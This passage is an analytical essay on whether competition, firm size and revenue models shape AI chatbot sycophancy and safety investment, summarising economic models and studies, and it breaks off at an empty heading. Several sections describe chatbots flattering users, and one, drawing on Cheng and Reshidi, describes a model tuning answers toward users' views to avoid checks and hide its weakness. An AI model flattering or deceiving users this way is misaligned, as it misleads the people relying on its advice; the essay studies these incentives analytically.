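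Suppose a user believes something is safe and asks a chatbot whether it is. Her confidence that the chatbot is excellent rises to 54% if it answers "safe" and falls to 43% if it answers "unsafe," because an excellent chatbot would probably have confirmed her belief. A provider that cares only about its reputation, and expects her never to learn the truth, therefore does better if its chatbot agrees with her.

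Now suppose she always learns the truth afterward. A right answer raises her confidence to 57%, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. Her confidence then averages 32% if the chatbot answers "unsafe" and 25% if it answers "safe," so the provider does better with the candid answer. With these numbers, the provider prefers candor if users learn the truth more than about 61% of the time.

Each additional rival adds another chance that a chatbot's wrong answer will be exposed. If each rival had an independent 20% chance of exposing a wrong answer, at least one of four rivals would expose it 59% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 67% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce bias, and they present several kinds of evidence consistent with that.

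Independence matters a great deal for chatbots, because twenty apps that run on the same model will tend to repeat the same mistake. Even separate models may agree with users on the same questions if their developers trained them on similar ratings. A rival's answer also helps only if the user sees it or hears about it from someone who has, and most US users regularly use only one chatbot app. Journalists and researchers can make some of these comparisons for them.

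The theory also predicts more bias in stories whose outcomes take a long time to emerge, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006). Rivalry should therefore improve the accuracy of computer code, which users can test within minutes, more than the accuracy of advice about a marriage or a career.

### When providers' biases cancel out

Competition might help users even if every provider is biased, as long as the biases differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this happens. In their main example, a doctor asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Each provider wants the patient to get better, but also wants the doctor to choose drugs from the company that made or sponsored its model.

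The numbers in the table are invented for the example. Three drugs would benefit a patient by 6, 8 and 5 points, and each provider adds 3 points for its own sponsor's drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Value to drug A's provider | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Value to drug B's provider | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Value to drug C's provider | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of the three providers | 7 | 9 | 6 |

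The provider sponsored by drug A's maker wants the doctor to prescribe A, although B is better for the patient. But the average value the three providers place on each drug is its benefit to the patient plus 1 point. Adding the same point to every drug doesn't change their ranking, so the average matches the doctor's goal.

The general condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goal. Formally, there must be weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

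|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a that the user could take and every state of the world y. Here Uᵢ is the value of the outcome to provider i, u is its value to the user, and ε is the largest error in the match.

Suppose one provider replaced its model with a fully candid one. The doctor would follow the candid advice, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider had made the change. In equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its model alone, so no provider prefers the candid outcome to the current one. The weighted average of their goals is therefore no higher under candor than it is now. That average is the doctor's own goal, so she is already doing as well as she would with a candid model, to within 2ε.

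Collina and colleagues prove this for three kinds of user:

- A user consults every provider and uses what she learns in the best possible way. Her result is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, provided that such a model could lead her to her best action.
- A user reports her honest estimates to every provider and usually, but not always, takes the action that looks best. She also does nearly as well as possible, if what she knows and what the models know overlap in the right way.
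- A user tries out all the providers and then uses only the best one. Her result is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, with no further assumption about the information involved.

They also tested whether some mix of providers' goals tends to come close to the user's. In one test, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person would, and these ratings stood in for the user's goal. The model then rated the same scenarios under 100 rewordings of those instructions, which stood in for 100 imperfect providers. The best weighted mix had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider's. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75%, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single provider. Mixes of nine language models also came closer to individual Americans' answers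 to opinion polls than any single model did.

Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six providers. Users always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and in most cases adding a second provider brought a significant gain. Like the reputation model, these results support having one rival more clearly than having many.

### Why shared biases remain

None of these tests involved flattery, and the theory is much less reassuring about it. The drug example works because the providers' biases oppose each other, but that changes if the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Each provider gains when she prescribes its sponsor's drug, and none gains when she prescribes nothing, so the average of their goals includes a 1-point bonus for prescribing any drug.

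Chatbot providers that profit from heavy use have the same kind of bias. When a user is deciding whether to keep chatting or go to bed, one provider's preference for its own chatbot cancels out a rival's preference for its own, but no provider gains if she goes to bed. The weights cannot remove a bias that all providers share because they cannot be negative.

More providers can dilute a shared interest in heavy use if each one cares only about its own product. For example, with twenty drug companies instead of three, the average bonus for prescribing falls from 1 point to 0.15. But adding providers does not dilute a tendency that every model learned from similar human ratings, such as agreeing with users too often.

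Independent errors average out as the number of providers grows, though possibly slowly. Collina and colleagues give a formula for a number of providers that is sufficient if each one aims at the user's goal and misses at random. For a decision with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, the formula gives 415 providers for 95% confidence that the error is below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may well be enough in practice, because the formula weights all providers equally and the best weights would do better.

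The model also assumes that each provider cares what the user ends up doing, even if she took her advice from a rival. That makes sense for a drug company but fits chatbots poorly, because a firm that earns its money from subscriptions has little stake in decisions people make with someone else's chatbot.

The users in the model also know how well they would do with each provider. If a user instead chose by how pleasant the answers were, she would not switch when a candid chatbot appeared, and the proof would fail at its first step. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylized and assumes users draw the right conclusions from what they learn. That is a strong assumption for advice whose quality users cannot judge even afterward.

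### Personalized models and shared ones

Their first paper assumes that all users want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) let users have different goals, and find that the result depends on whether providers can offer each user a different model. If they can, then under a similar condition every user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model that had only the information all the providers share. If one user were poorly served, some provider could gain by offering her a better model without changing anything for its other users.

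If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. In a simplified version of the paper's counterexample, two users would both benefit from the same information. The first provider gains 1 point if user 1 learns the truth and acts on it, but 2 points if user 2 stays uninformed and does nothing. The second provider's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. Because a model that informs one user informs both, it would leave a provider with 1 point instead of 2. Both providers therefore offer models that reveal nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing its model alone.

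When a provider offers all users the same model, the arrival of a user with unusual goals can weaken the guarantee for existing users, because the provider may withhold information from everybody to keep it from the newcomer. The guarantee for existing users does not weaken in this way if models are personalized.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that a matching user profile makes models agree with mistakes more often. But the theory assumes that users know which provider serves them best. A user who mistakes agreement for good service could end up with the provider that best tailors its flattery to her. So personalization makes providers compete harder on whatever users choose by, which may not be accuracy.

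Collina and colleagues also tested their conditions on opinion polls, with demographic groups as the users and existing language models as the providers. As they added models, the best mix of them matched each group's answers more closely. Some groups were consistently harder to match, and among political groups the hardest were people who called themselves very conservative. Adding similar models might not help such users much.

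### When more choice leaves users worse off

Extra choice can backfire even if users judge quality perfectly. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study a market in which platforms choose a model from a common pool and users choose the platform whose model suits them best. In one of their examples there are two platforms and two equally large types of user, who rate the available models as follows:

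| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A users | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Type B users | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

If only models 1 and 2 exist, one platform offers each. Type A users get 0.90 and type B users get 0.80, for an average of 0.85.

When model 3 arrives, the platform offering model 1 switches to model 3 because type A users like it slightly better. The other platform could keep offering model 2 to type B users and score 0.40 on Wei and colleagues' measure, market share weighted by quality. But it can score 0.42 by switching to model 3 too and taking half of the users. Both platforms end up with model 3, type B users drop to 0.77, and the average falls to 0.84.

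The loss is tiny, and the example shows only that such an outcome is possible. Wei and colleagues also identify conditions under which an extra platform does users no harm. The example still matters for a market with thousands of apps and few underlying models. If the apps all settle on the same model, users get little variety in advice despite the many brands, and rivals become less likely to expose each other's errors.

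### Competing on safety

Competition can also give firms a reason to spend money on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms, such as travel agencies, that build chatbots on one provider's language model. A chatbot saves an agency money, but it may give a customer unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, which then damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the language model safer and negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add, and the agencies compete for customers.

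Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they only move from one firm to another. The ratio between what a cut in accident costs is worth to the agency and what it is worth to the industry is

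(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 2.33. If accident costs are also inversely proportional to safety data, and the agencies do most of the safety work themselves, each chatbot gets about 53% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit.

Adding firms does not necessarily make chatbots safer, because competition also leaves each firm with less business to protect. Under the same assumptions, each chatbot gets 17% less safety data in a market with five agencies than with two, and 33% less with ten. The trend reverses with enough agencies. The provider's spending benefits all its customers at once, so it has more reason to invest when more of them pay fees.

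The provider may still invest too little in safety, because it negotiates with one agency at a time and receives only part of the value that a safer model creates. The agencies would be willing to pay jointly for more safety, but they can't when each negotiates separately.

Tsoy also considers a market with several model providers, though only informally, and argues that their number affects their fees but not the level of safety investment. That argument seems to assume that each provider still serves as many firms as before. If ten providers split the same customers, each would recover less of its safety spending and, by Tsoy's formulas, would invest less. Tsoy does expect safety to be generally lower when firms use an open-weight model, because no provider is paying for improvements that benefit all the firms.

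The most important assumption is that accidents cost the firm that runs the chatbot money. This is reasonable for a travel agency whose chatbot misleads a paying customer, but much less so when the harm falls on outsiders or when nobody traces it back to the chatbot. If accidents cost the firm nothing, the model predicts that it will spend nothing on safety. A companion app that keeps its users by flattering them might even lose money if it stopped. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result covers only everyday failures.

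Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that leading developers already compete to make their models better behaved. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, published the paper. Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models has given developers powerful incentives to build better tools for finding and correcting misbehavior. One such tool is Petri, an automated auditor that holds realistic conversations with a model to try to provoke deception, sycophancy and other faults. A second model then scores the conversations. Rinehart points to a sharp fall in misbehavior on these audits during 2025, even as models became more capable.

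Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people usually learn what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes. Each correction adds to what developers know and makes the next one easier. Rinehart concedes that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

The most persuasive part of this argument is that scores make misbehavior visible. If customers see the scores and care about them, a provider can win business by improving, and one that neglects the problem has more to lose. Published audits raise p in the reputation condition.

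But the improvement over 2025 is weak evidence that competition caused it. A monopolist with the same tools might have made the same progress because it wanted a more reliable product or because its researchers cared about the problem. Rinehart has no market with less competition to use as a comparison. The article also excludes Elon Musk's xAI from the general improvement, although xAI faced the same rivals as the companies that did improve.

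## The case that large, profitable firms invest more in safety

Large firms can spread the cost of safety work over more customers, and profitable ones can pay for it more easily. Whether they also have more reason to pay for it is a version of an old dispute about innovation. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 argument that big business may have done more to raise living standards than to hold them down. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention, because the profits from it partly replace those the monopolist already earns.

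### Schumpeter and Arrow

Schumpeter's side of the argument is partly about scale. If a new method costs $10 million to develop and saves a firm $1 per customer, a firm with 50 million customers comes out $40 million ahead, while one with 5 million loses $5 million unless it can grow or sell the method to others. Schumpeter also thought that firms need the prospect of some market power, since research doesn't pay if rivals copy the result and immediately drive the price down to cost.

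A hypothetical market illustrates Arrow's side. Customers buy 100 − P units when the price is P dollars, and each unit costs $50 to make. An invention cuts that cost to $30, and the inventor gets a permanent patent.

A monopolist that made the invention would lower its price from $75 to $65, and its profit would rise from $625 to $1,225, a gain of $600. Firms in a competitive market start out selling at cost and making no profit. If one of them makes the invention, it can sell 50 units at just under $50 each and make a profit of about $1,000. An invention that costs $800 to develop is therefore worthwhile for the competitive firm but not for the monopolist.

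The result reverses if rivals can copy the invention. The price falls to $30 and an inventor in a competitive market earns nothing, while a monopolist still gains $600.

Arrow's result also reverses if an outsider might get the patent first. His monopolist has little reason to innovate partly because nobody threatens it. If an outsider with the patent would take the whole market, the monopolist would earn $1,225 with the patent and nothing without it, so it would pay more for the patent than the outsider's $1,000. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace this point to a 1982 paper by Gilbert and Newbery.

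*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys many economic models of competition and innovation. In these models, competition generally encourages innovation when inventors can keep others from using their inventions, and generally discourages it when they can't. The second case often applies to safety methods, because developers publish many of them.

### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the two effects in one model. Two firms share each industry. If their technology is equally good, fierce competition leaves them little profit, and each can earn more by getting a step ahead. If one firm is behind, fierce competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it tries less hard to do so.

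The table applies their formulas to a hypothetical example. A leader earns a profit of 0.5, and a laggard catches up at a rate of 0.3 even if it spends nothing on research. Competition is fiercer when two evenly matched firms can keep less of the profit a leader would earn.

| Profit each level firm keeps, as a share of a leader's | Research effort of a level firm | Research effort of a laggard | Industries with level firms | Overall rate of innovation |
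|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 25% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, evenly matched firms try harder to innovate, and one of them soon pulls ahead. More industries then have a discouraged laggard, which eventually outweighs the extra effort of the evenly matched firms. Innovation therefore rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. It varies by only about 2% over the whole curve in this case, and with other numbers it can rise or fall steadily.

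Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 companies listed in London, grouped into 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it, and treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition.

Patenting peaked at a profit margin of about 5%, close to the median. Their preferred estimates imply about 36% fewer weighted patents at a margin of 10% than at the peak, and about 44% fewer at zero. Because successful innovation can itself change margins, they also used shifts in competition from privatizations, merger investigations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

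The evidence is weaker for the falling side of the curve, which Schumpeter's argument depends on. Gelman (2025) notes in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* that the original curve fits the data poorly there. Gelman's reanalysis also produced an inverted U, but only under the assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry.

Studies of US data found different patterns. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found that more competition went with slightly less patenting among publicly traded US manufacturers. An earlier draft (Hashmi, 2011) had reported a positive relationship, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the choice of data and method. *Competition & Innovation* (Correa and Ornaghi, 2014) found faster technological progress in more competitive US manufacturing industries, whether measured by patents or by productivity.

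Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, quotes the economist Massimo Motta's view that the only robust conclusion is that monopoly is worse than competition.

None of this settles how many AI firms would be best. The model always has two firms per industry, and the British data measure profit margins rather than the number of firms.

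### What survives of Schumpeter's claim

Large firms can be more innovative than small ones even if concentrated industries are less innovative than competitive ones. Gilbert describes a British study in which more concentrated industries produced fewer innovations, but the larger firms within an industry produced more. *Competition and Innovation in Automobile Markets* similarly reports that patenting by nine carmakers in the United States from 1969 to 2012 rose both with their own market share and with competition in the market as a whole.

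Gilbert finds moderate support for the idea that larger firms have an advantage in process innovations, which make production cheaper or better. A firm mostly uses these innovations itself, so their value grows with its output. Gilbert finds little evidence that monopoly or high concentration promotes innovation in new products.

The size of the business unit also seems to matter more than the size of the whole company. In a study that Gilbert cites, unit size explained most of the differences in spending on process research, and the parent company's total sales explained almost nothing more. If safety research follows the same pattern, Google's incentive to invest in it depends more on how many people use Gemini than on the profits of Google's search engine.

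Shapiro argues that concentration matters less to innovation than whether firms can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better, and whether they can keep enough of the gain. Safety research can easily fail on both counts, because customers may not notice that a chatbot has become safer and rivals can use a published method for free.

### Safety research as a shared cost

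Suppose a method for preventing harmful answers costs $10 million to develop and would prevent $40 million of harm if every provider used it. The developer publishes it, and every provider adopts it. Each provider then prevents harm in proportion to its market share, but it gains only part of that benefit, through customers it keeps or lawsuits it avoids.

The table gives the developer's gain in millions of dollars, before the cost of the research. The numbers are invented.

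| Developer's market share | All of the benefit comes back | Half comes back | A fifth comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 25% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

A firm recovers the cost of the research only if it gains at least 10. With twenty equal firms, none would develop the method alone, although it is worth four times its cost. This is the best economic argument that fragmentation would weaken safety research. But even a monopolist won't pay for the research if it receives only a fifth of the benefit, which is likely when the harm falls on people who don't use its product or when users can't tell what caused the harm.

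The argument also depends on how the market fragments. If one firm keeps half the market and fifty small firms share the rest, the large firm may still pay for the method, and the small ones get it for free. Adding small firms therefore harms research less than breaking up the leader does.

Even with published research to draw on, each developer still has to test its own model before release, and much of the cost is the same whether the model has a million users or a billion. This puts small firms that train their own models at a disadvantage. Firms that build apps on another developer's model benefit from much of that developer's work, but they still need to test what they add.

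Safety methods spread between firms. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, the automated auditor that Rinehart praises, as open-source software, so any rival can use it. Meta published the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that gives evidence on which kinds of ratings reward flattery. Both companies are large, which fits the argument, but two examples cannot show that large firms spend more on safety per user. Academics also publish safety research, including Shapira and colleagues' analysis of how training amplifies sycophancy, so providers are not its only source.

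A firm could instead keep a safety method secret and advertise its chatbot as safer. If customers believed the claim, Arrow's reasoning would apply, and a small challenger would have more to gain than a leader that already had most of the customers. But the method would not protect people who use other chatbots.

Another reason the studies of innovation are weak evidence about safety is that they mostly count patents or measure productivity. An AI company that innovates to get ahead of its rivals may well focus on making its model more capable, and may move engineers away from safety to do it.

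High profits might still help if a firm's managers care about safety for its own sake. Investors will finance research at a small company if they expect it to be profitable, but they have little reason to finance safety work that never will be. A highly profitable firm can afford that work anyway. Griffith and Van Reenen quote the economist John Hicks's remark that the best of all monopoly profits is "a quiet life." Managers can use that freedom to test carefully or to neglect their product, so the argument depends heavily on who runs the firm.

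### Which customers a monopolist tries to please

Even a monopolist that invests heavily in quality may choose the wrong kind. Michael Spence showed why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A firm that charges everyone the same price has to set it low enough for the marginal customer, the one who is only just willing to buy. It therefore improves its product until

number of customers × value of a further improvement to the marginal customer = cost of that improvement

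For the same number of customers, the best choice for society depends instead on the value to the average customer, which can be higher or lower.

Suppose a monopoly chatbot has 50 regular users, who know that flattery leads them into mistakes, and 50 casual users, who enjoy it. The chatbot costs nothing to run, with or without flattery.

| | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each regular user | $30 | $22 |
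| Value to each casual user | $16 | $20 |
| Average value | $23 | $21 |
| Most profitable single price | $16 | $20 |
| Revenue | $1,600 | $2,000 |

The monopolist chooses flattery because it raises what the casual users will pay, although it makes the chatbot worse for the average user. A rival could offer the regular users a candid chatbot for $25, and they would be better off switching.

Personalization weakens this objection for chatbots. The monopolist in the example could sell the candid version for just under $28 and the flattering one for $20, and earn almost $2,400. It would then have a reason to offer the candid version to the people who want it.

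Competing firms also have marginal customers, the people who are close to switching. If those people like flattery more than the average user does, competition will push firms toward flattery too. If regular users did not realize that flattery was harming them, they would not pay extra for candor from any firm.

### Whether AI firms earn lasting profits

The case for large, profitable firms assumes that large AI firms will be profitable. They might be if AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online companion, argues that it is not.

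Their main opponents are the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who point out that training a model is expensive while answering one more question is cheap. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. A provider with many users also collects more data, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small relative to demand. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5, and perhaps $5 billion for running OpenAI's models, with expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

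Rivals can also catch up cheaply. The essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, not counting the cost of earlier research.

Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters less than it used to, because developers now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers. They cite OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model less useful.

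Goldstein and Salib argue convincingly that several firms can survive, but less convincingly that fixed costs are small. They acknowledge that the frontier companies operate at a significant loss, and they attribute this mainly to spending on research and growth. But if a company has to keep spending on research every year to stay at the frontier, competing costs more than the price of one training run. Shapiro notes that when fixed research costs are large relative to sales, substantial concentration is inevitable.

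The losses also weaken the claim that leading labs can afford safety because they are profitable. That claim fits Google, which has its search business, better than it fits companies that rely on investors. A company that loses money now may still have a lot to lose from a damaged reputation if it expects to earn a lot later.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's level of concentration in the AI market may be close to ideal for innovation, because leaders earn temporary profits until followers catch up. Their argument relies on the disputed "inverted U" theory, which holds that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition, and it concerns better and cheaper models rather than safer ones.

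Short leads may even discourage testing. If rivals will catch up in six months whatever the leader does, the leader loses a sixth of its head start by delaying a release one month for testing. It loses much less if rivals learn mainly from the released model, because a later release then delays them too.

Large firms may also end up with very thin margins. In one scenario in the essay, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 but keep only 1% of it, or $100 billion, as profit. If a dollar of profit next year is worth 90 cents today, each company's future profits are worth $900 billion. A company that lowered quality to cut its costs by a tenth for one year would save $990 billion, so it would gain even if every customer found out and left. A company half the size would face the same choice, because its savings and its future profits would both be half as large.

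## The case that revenue models and legal rules matter more than the number of firms

On this view, a chatbot's behavior depends mainly on how its provider makes money and what the law makes the provider pay for. A large company and a small startup that both sell subscriptions may have more in common with each other than with a company that sells advertising.

### Subscriptions

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave the best-known version of the revenue argument in August 2025 in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview for The Verge's podcast. He said OpenAI has no particular incentive to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT, because the product is free and people who like it subscribe.

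Subscription pricing gives OpenAI some reason not to maximize use. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and every message uses OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI also began showing notifications to people who used ChatGPT to an extreme degree, which a company that earned money by the minute would have less reason to do.

But subscribers can cancel, and people tend to keep paying for things they use habitually. Suppose an extra hour of use costs the provider 20 cents and makes a customer one percentage point more likely to keep a subscription worth $100 in future profit. The provider then gains an average of $1 for its 20 cents. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI does pay attention to retention. It was one of the main topics of Turley's conversation with Rachitsky, *Inside ChatGPT*, and the episode notes describe users who leave ChatGPT and come back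 months later to use it more.

In Turley's account, people pay because they like the product, and flattery may be an easy way to make them like it. Shortly before the interview with Heath, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users wrote that they had lost a friend. Although overall usage was growing, OpenAI quickly brought back GPT-4o, the more agreeable model, for paying subscribers. Turley said that GPT-5 would get some of GPT-4o's warmth, but warmth is not the same as sycophancy, and he described GPT-5 as much less sycophantic.

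OpenAI's worst known case of flattery also predates its advertising. The company withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, nine months before it announced any ads. Training on users' votes can make a subscription business's model flattering, whether or not flattery is profitable.

Usage can also matter to investors. OpenAI has set internal targets for daily users, and The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) links the company's push for advertising revenue to a possible stock market listing. A company that wants to impress investors with its number of users has a reason to bring people back often, even if it doesn't care how long they stay.

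### Advertising

Turley's description of the business was out of date within months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers in the free version and in Go, a plan that costs $8 a month in the United States, but not in the more expensive plans. Turley had declined to rule out ads in the 2025 interview, according to *The head of ChatGPT won't rule out adding ads*.

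OpenAI's ad sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income; even in 2025, the company expected total revenue of more than $13 billion.

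OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimize for time spent. The second promise matters more for flattery, because a company can keep ads separate from its chatbot's answers and still earn more when people send more messages. When OpenAI began testing ads, it let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. That is a sensible way to cover costs, but it also shows how closely OpenAI connects messages with ad revenue.

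Anthropic has said publicly that it will not put ads in its chatbot. *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to maximize engagement, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic says it may change this policy and promises to explain why if it does. Google and Meta, by contrast, already put ads in AI products, according to Mediaweek.

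Anthropic gives up less by going without ads than a consumer company would, because it earns much of its money from businesses. A provider without ads still earns more when its model is used more, since companies that build on the model through its API usually pay by the amount of text. But these customers see the bill and have a reason to object to needlessly long answers.

This division does not follow firm size. Google and Meta are very large, and the market leader adopted ads while a smaller rival refused them. But the number of firms and the source of their revenue are not entirely separate explanations, because competition may influence which revenue model a firm chooses. If rivals offer good chatbots for free, a provider will struggle to charge everyone, and advertising is an obvious alternative.

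### When platforms compete for attention

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) study how the two interact. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but once she has joined, each extra minute on it is worth more to her. She knows how addictive each platform is when she chooses which to join, and she then divides her time among them. The platforms are free and earn money in proportion to the time she spends on them.

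Flattery would fit this description if people would rather sign up for a candid chatbot but chat longer with one that praises them.

In the model, competition has two opposite effects on how addictive platforms are. A user with alternatives loses little by refusing to join an addictive platform, so each platform has to make itself less addictive to attract her. But once she has joined several, a platform can draw her time away from the others by becoming more addictive.

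Ichihashi and Kim show that the balance depends on whether the user has time to spare. In their illustration, a platform gives her a benefit of 1 − e^−(a−d), where a is the time she spends on it and d is its addictiveness. Each unit of time she spends subtracts 0.5 from this benefit. With a single platform that was not addictive, she would choose to spend 0.69 units of time on it. The table applies their formulas to a user with 0.6 units of time available and to one with 1.2.

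| Competing platforms | Addictiveness when time is scarce (0.6) | Addictiveness when time is ample (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

When a user has little time, a monopolist gets all of it anyway and gains nothing by making its service worse. Two rivals each make their service worse to try to get a larger share of that time, which leaves the user 26% worse off than with the monopolist. When the user has ample time, a monopolist makes its service so addictive that she is barely willing to join, and competition from a rival forces it to make the service less addictive.

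With five platforms, all of them become less addictive in this example, because each gets so little of her time that she would readily skip one. But rivalry still does some harm, since a single owner of all five would choose zero addictiveness in both columns, as she would spend all her available time on them anyway. Ichihashi and Kim also find that if addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competing platforms are always more addictive than the same platforms under joint control. The platforms would then profit from an agreement to limit such features.

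The source of revenue matters more than the number of platforms. If platforms charge a fixed price and earn nothing from the user's time, they all choose zero addictiveness, however many there are, because the user will pay more for a better service. She is not always better off, since she now has to pay. In a version of the example where the user gives up nothing by spending time on the platforms, a user with 0.6 units of time and two platforms is 7% better off with the free, mildly addictive services than with paid, non-addictive ones.

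This is good support for the view that revenue models matter more than the number of firms, but only if users notice flattery and will pay to avoid it.

The concern about competition in this model also depends on people using several platforms. If each user could join only one, competition between two or more platforms would reduce addictiveness to zero, even without subscription fees. Most US users regularly use just one chatbot app, which is somewhat reassuring. But they also use social media, video and games, so even a monopoly chatbot would compete for their time.

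### Flattery to look reliable

A company that charges a fixed price still wants to look reliable. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows mathematically that this wish alone can produce sycophancy, even if the company earns nothing when its chatbot agrees with users.

They imagine a company that advertises its model's accuracy, perhaps on mathematics. A user asks about something else, such as a legal problem, and mentions what she already thinks. She doesn't know whether the model is weaker on her topic than the advertising suggests, so she judges its reliability partly by its answer.

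A model with strong evidence should move well away from the user's view when the evidence points elsewhere, while a model with weak evidence should stay closer to it. A weak model's honest answers therefore cluster near what users already believe, and a company that wants to hide the weakness will make the model exaggerate how far its answers are from those beliefs. Boldness looks like a sign of quality here because the answers are estimates, whereas in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of the news, agreement does because a source can only choose between two answers.

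Checking answers reduces the exaggeration but does not end it. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's illustrations, the advertised model would give its evidence 97% of the weight and the user's starting view 3%, while the actual model should give its evidence only 30%. Suppose a user expects her business to make $100,000 and the model's honest estimate is $90,000. The company does best if the model answers about $82,000 when she never checks, about $88,000 when she checks a quarter of all answers, and $89,400 when she checks every answer.

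People may accept an answer that matches their expectations but look up one that surprises them. A check usually hurts the weaker model, because its typical error in this illustration is almost five times as large as the advertised model's. The company therefore wants to avoid checks, and answers close to the user's own view attract the fewest.

If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by pulling at least some answers toward what users already think. In the same illustration, if the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to nearly 25% for a very surprising one, the model pulls about 85% of its answers toward the user's view and exaggerates only the most surprising ones. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honest answers the company's best policy.

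Bolder advertising makes sycophancy worse, because a check then exposes a larger shortfall. Sycophancy disappears as the model becomes nearly as good on the user's topic as the company advertises. It also fades when the model knows almost nothing about the topic, because the company then needs exaggeration to make the model look informed.

This result doesn't depend on competition, since the model has only one company and one user. Cheng and Reshidi mention competition for users as a reason a company would want to look reliable, but a monopolist has the same reason if disappointed users might give up on chatbots. If fiercer competition made a good reputation more valuable, the result would not change, because looking reliable is already the company's only goal in the model.

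Rivals could still matter by changing how people check a chatbot's answers. A second chatbot makes checking easier, but if people consult it only when the first one's answer surprises them, the first one's provider has more reason to make it agree with them. If they consult it regardless of the answer, that provider has more reason to make its chatbot exaggerate. This complicates the argument that rivals keep each other honest by exposing mistakes.

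Cheng and Reshidi identify a possible motive in theory, but they have no data on how strong it is. They take users' checking habits as given and assume that users know how the company has tuned its model, which few real users do.

### Laws, letters and lawsuits

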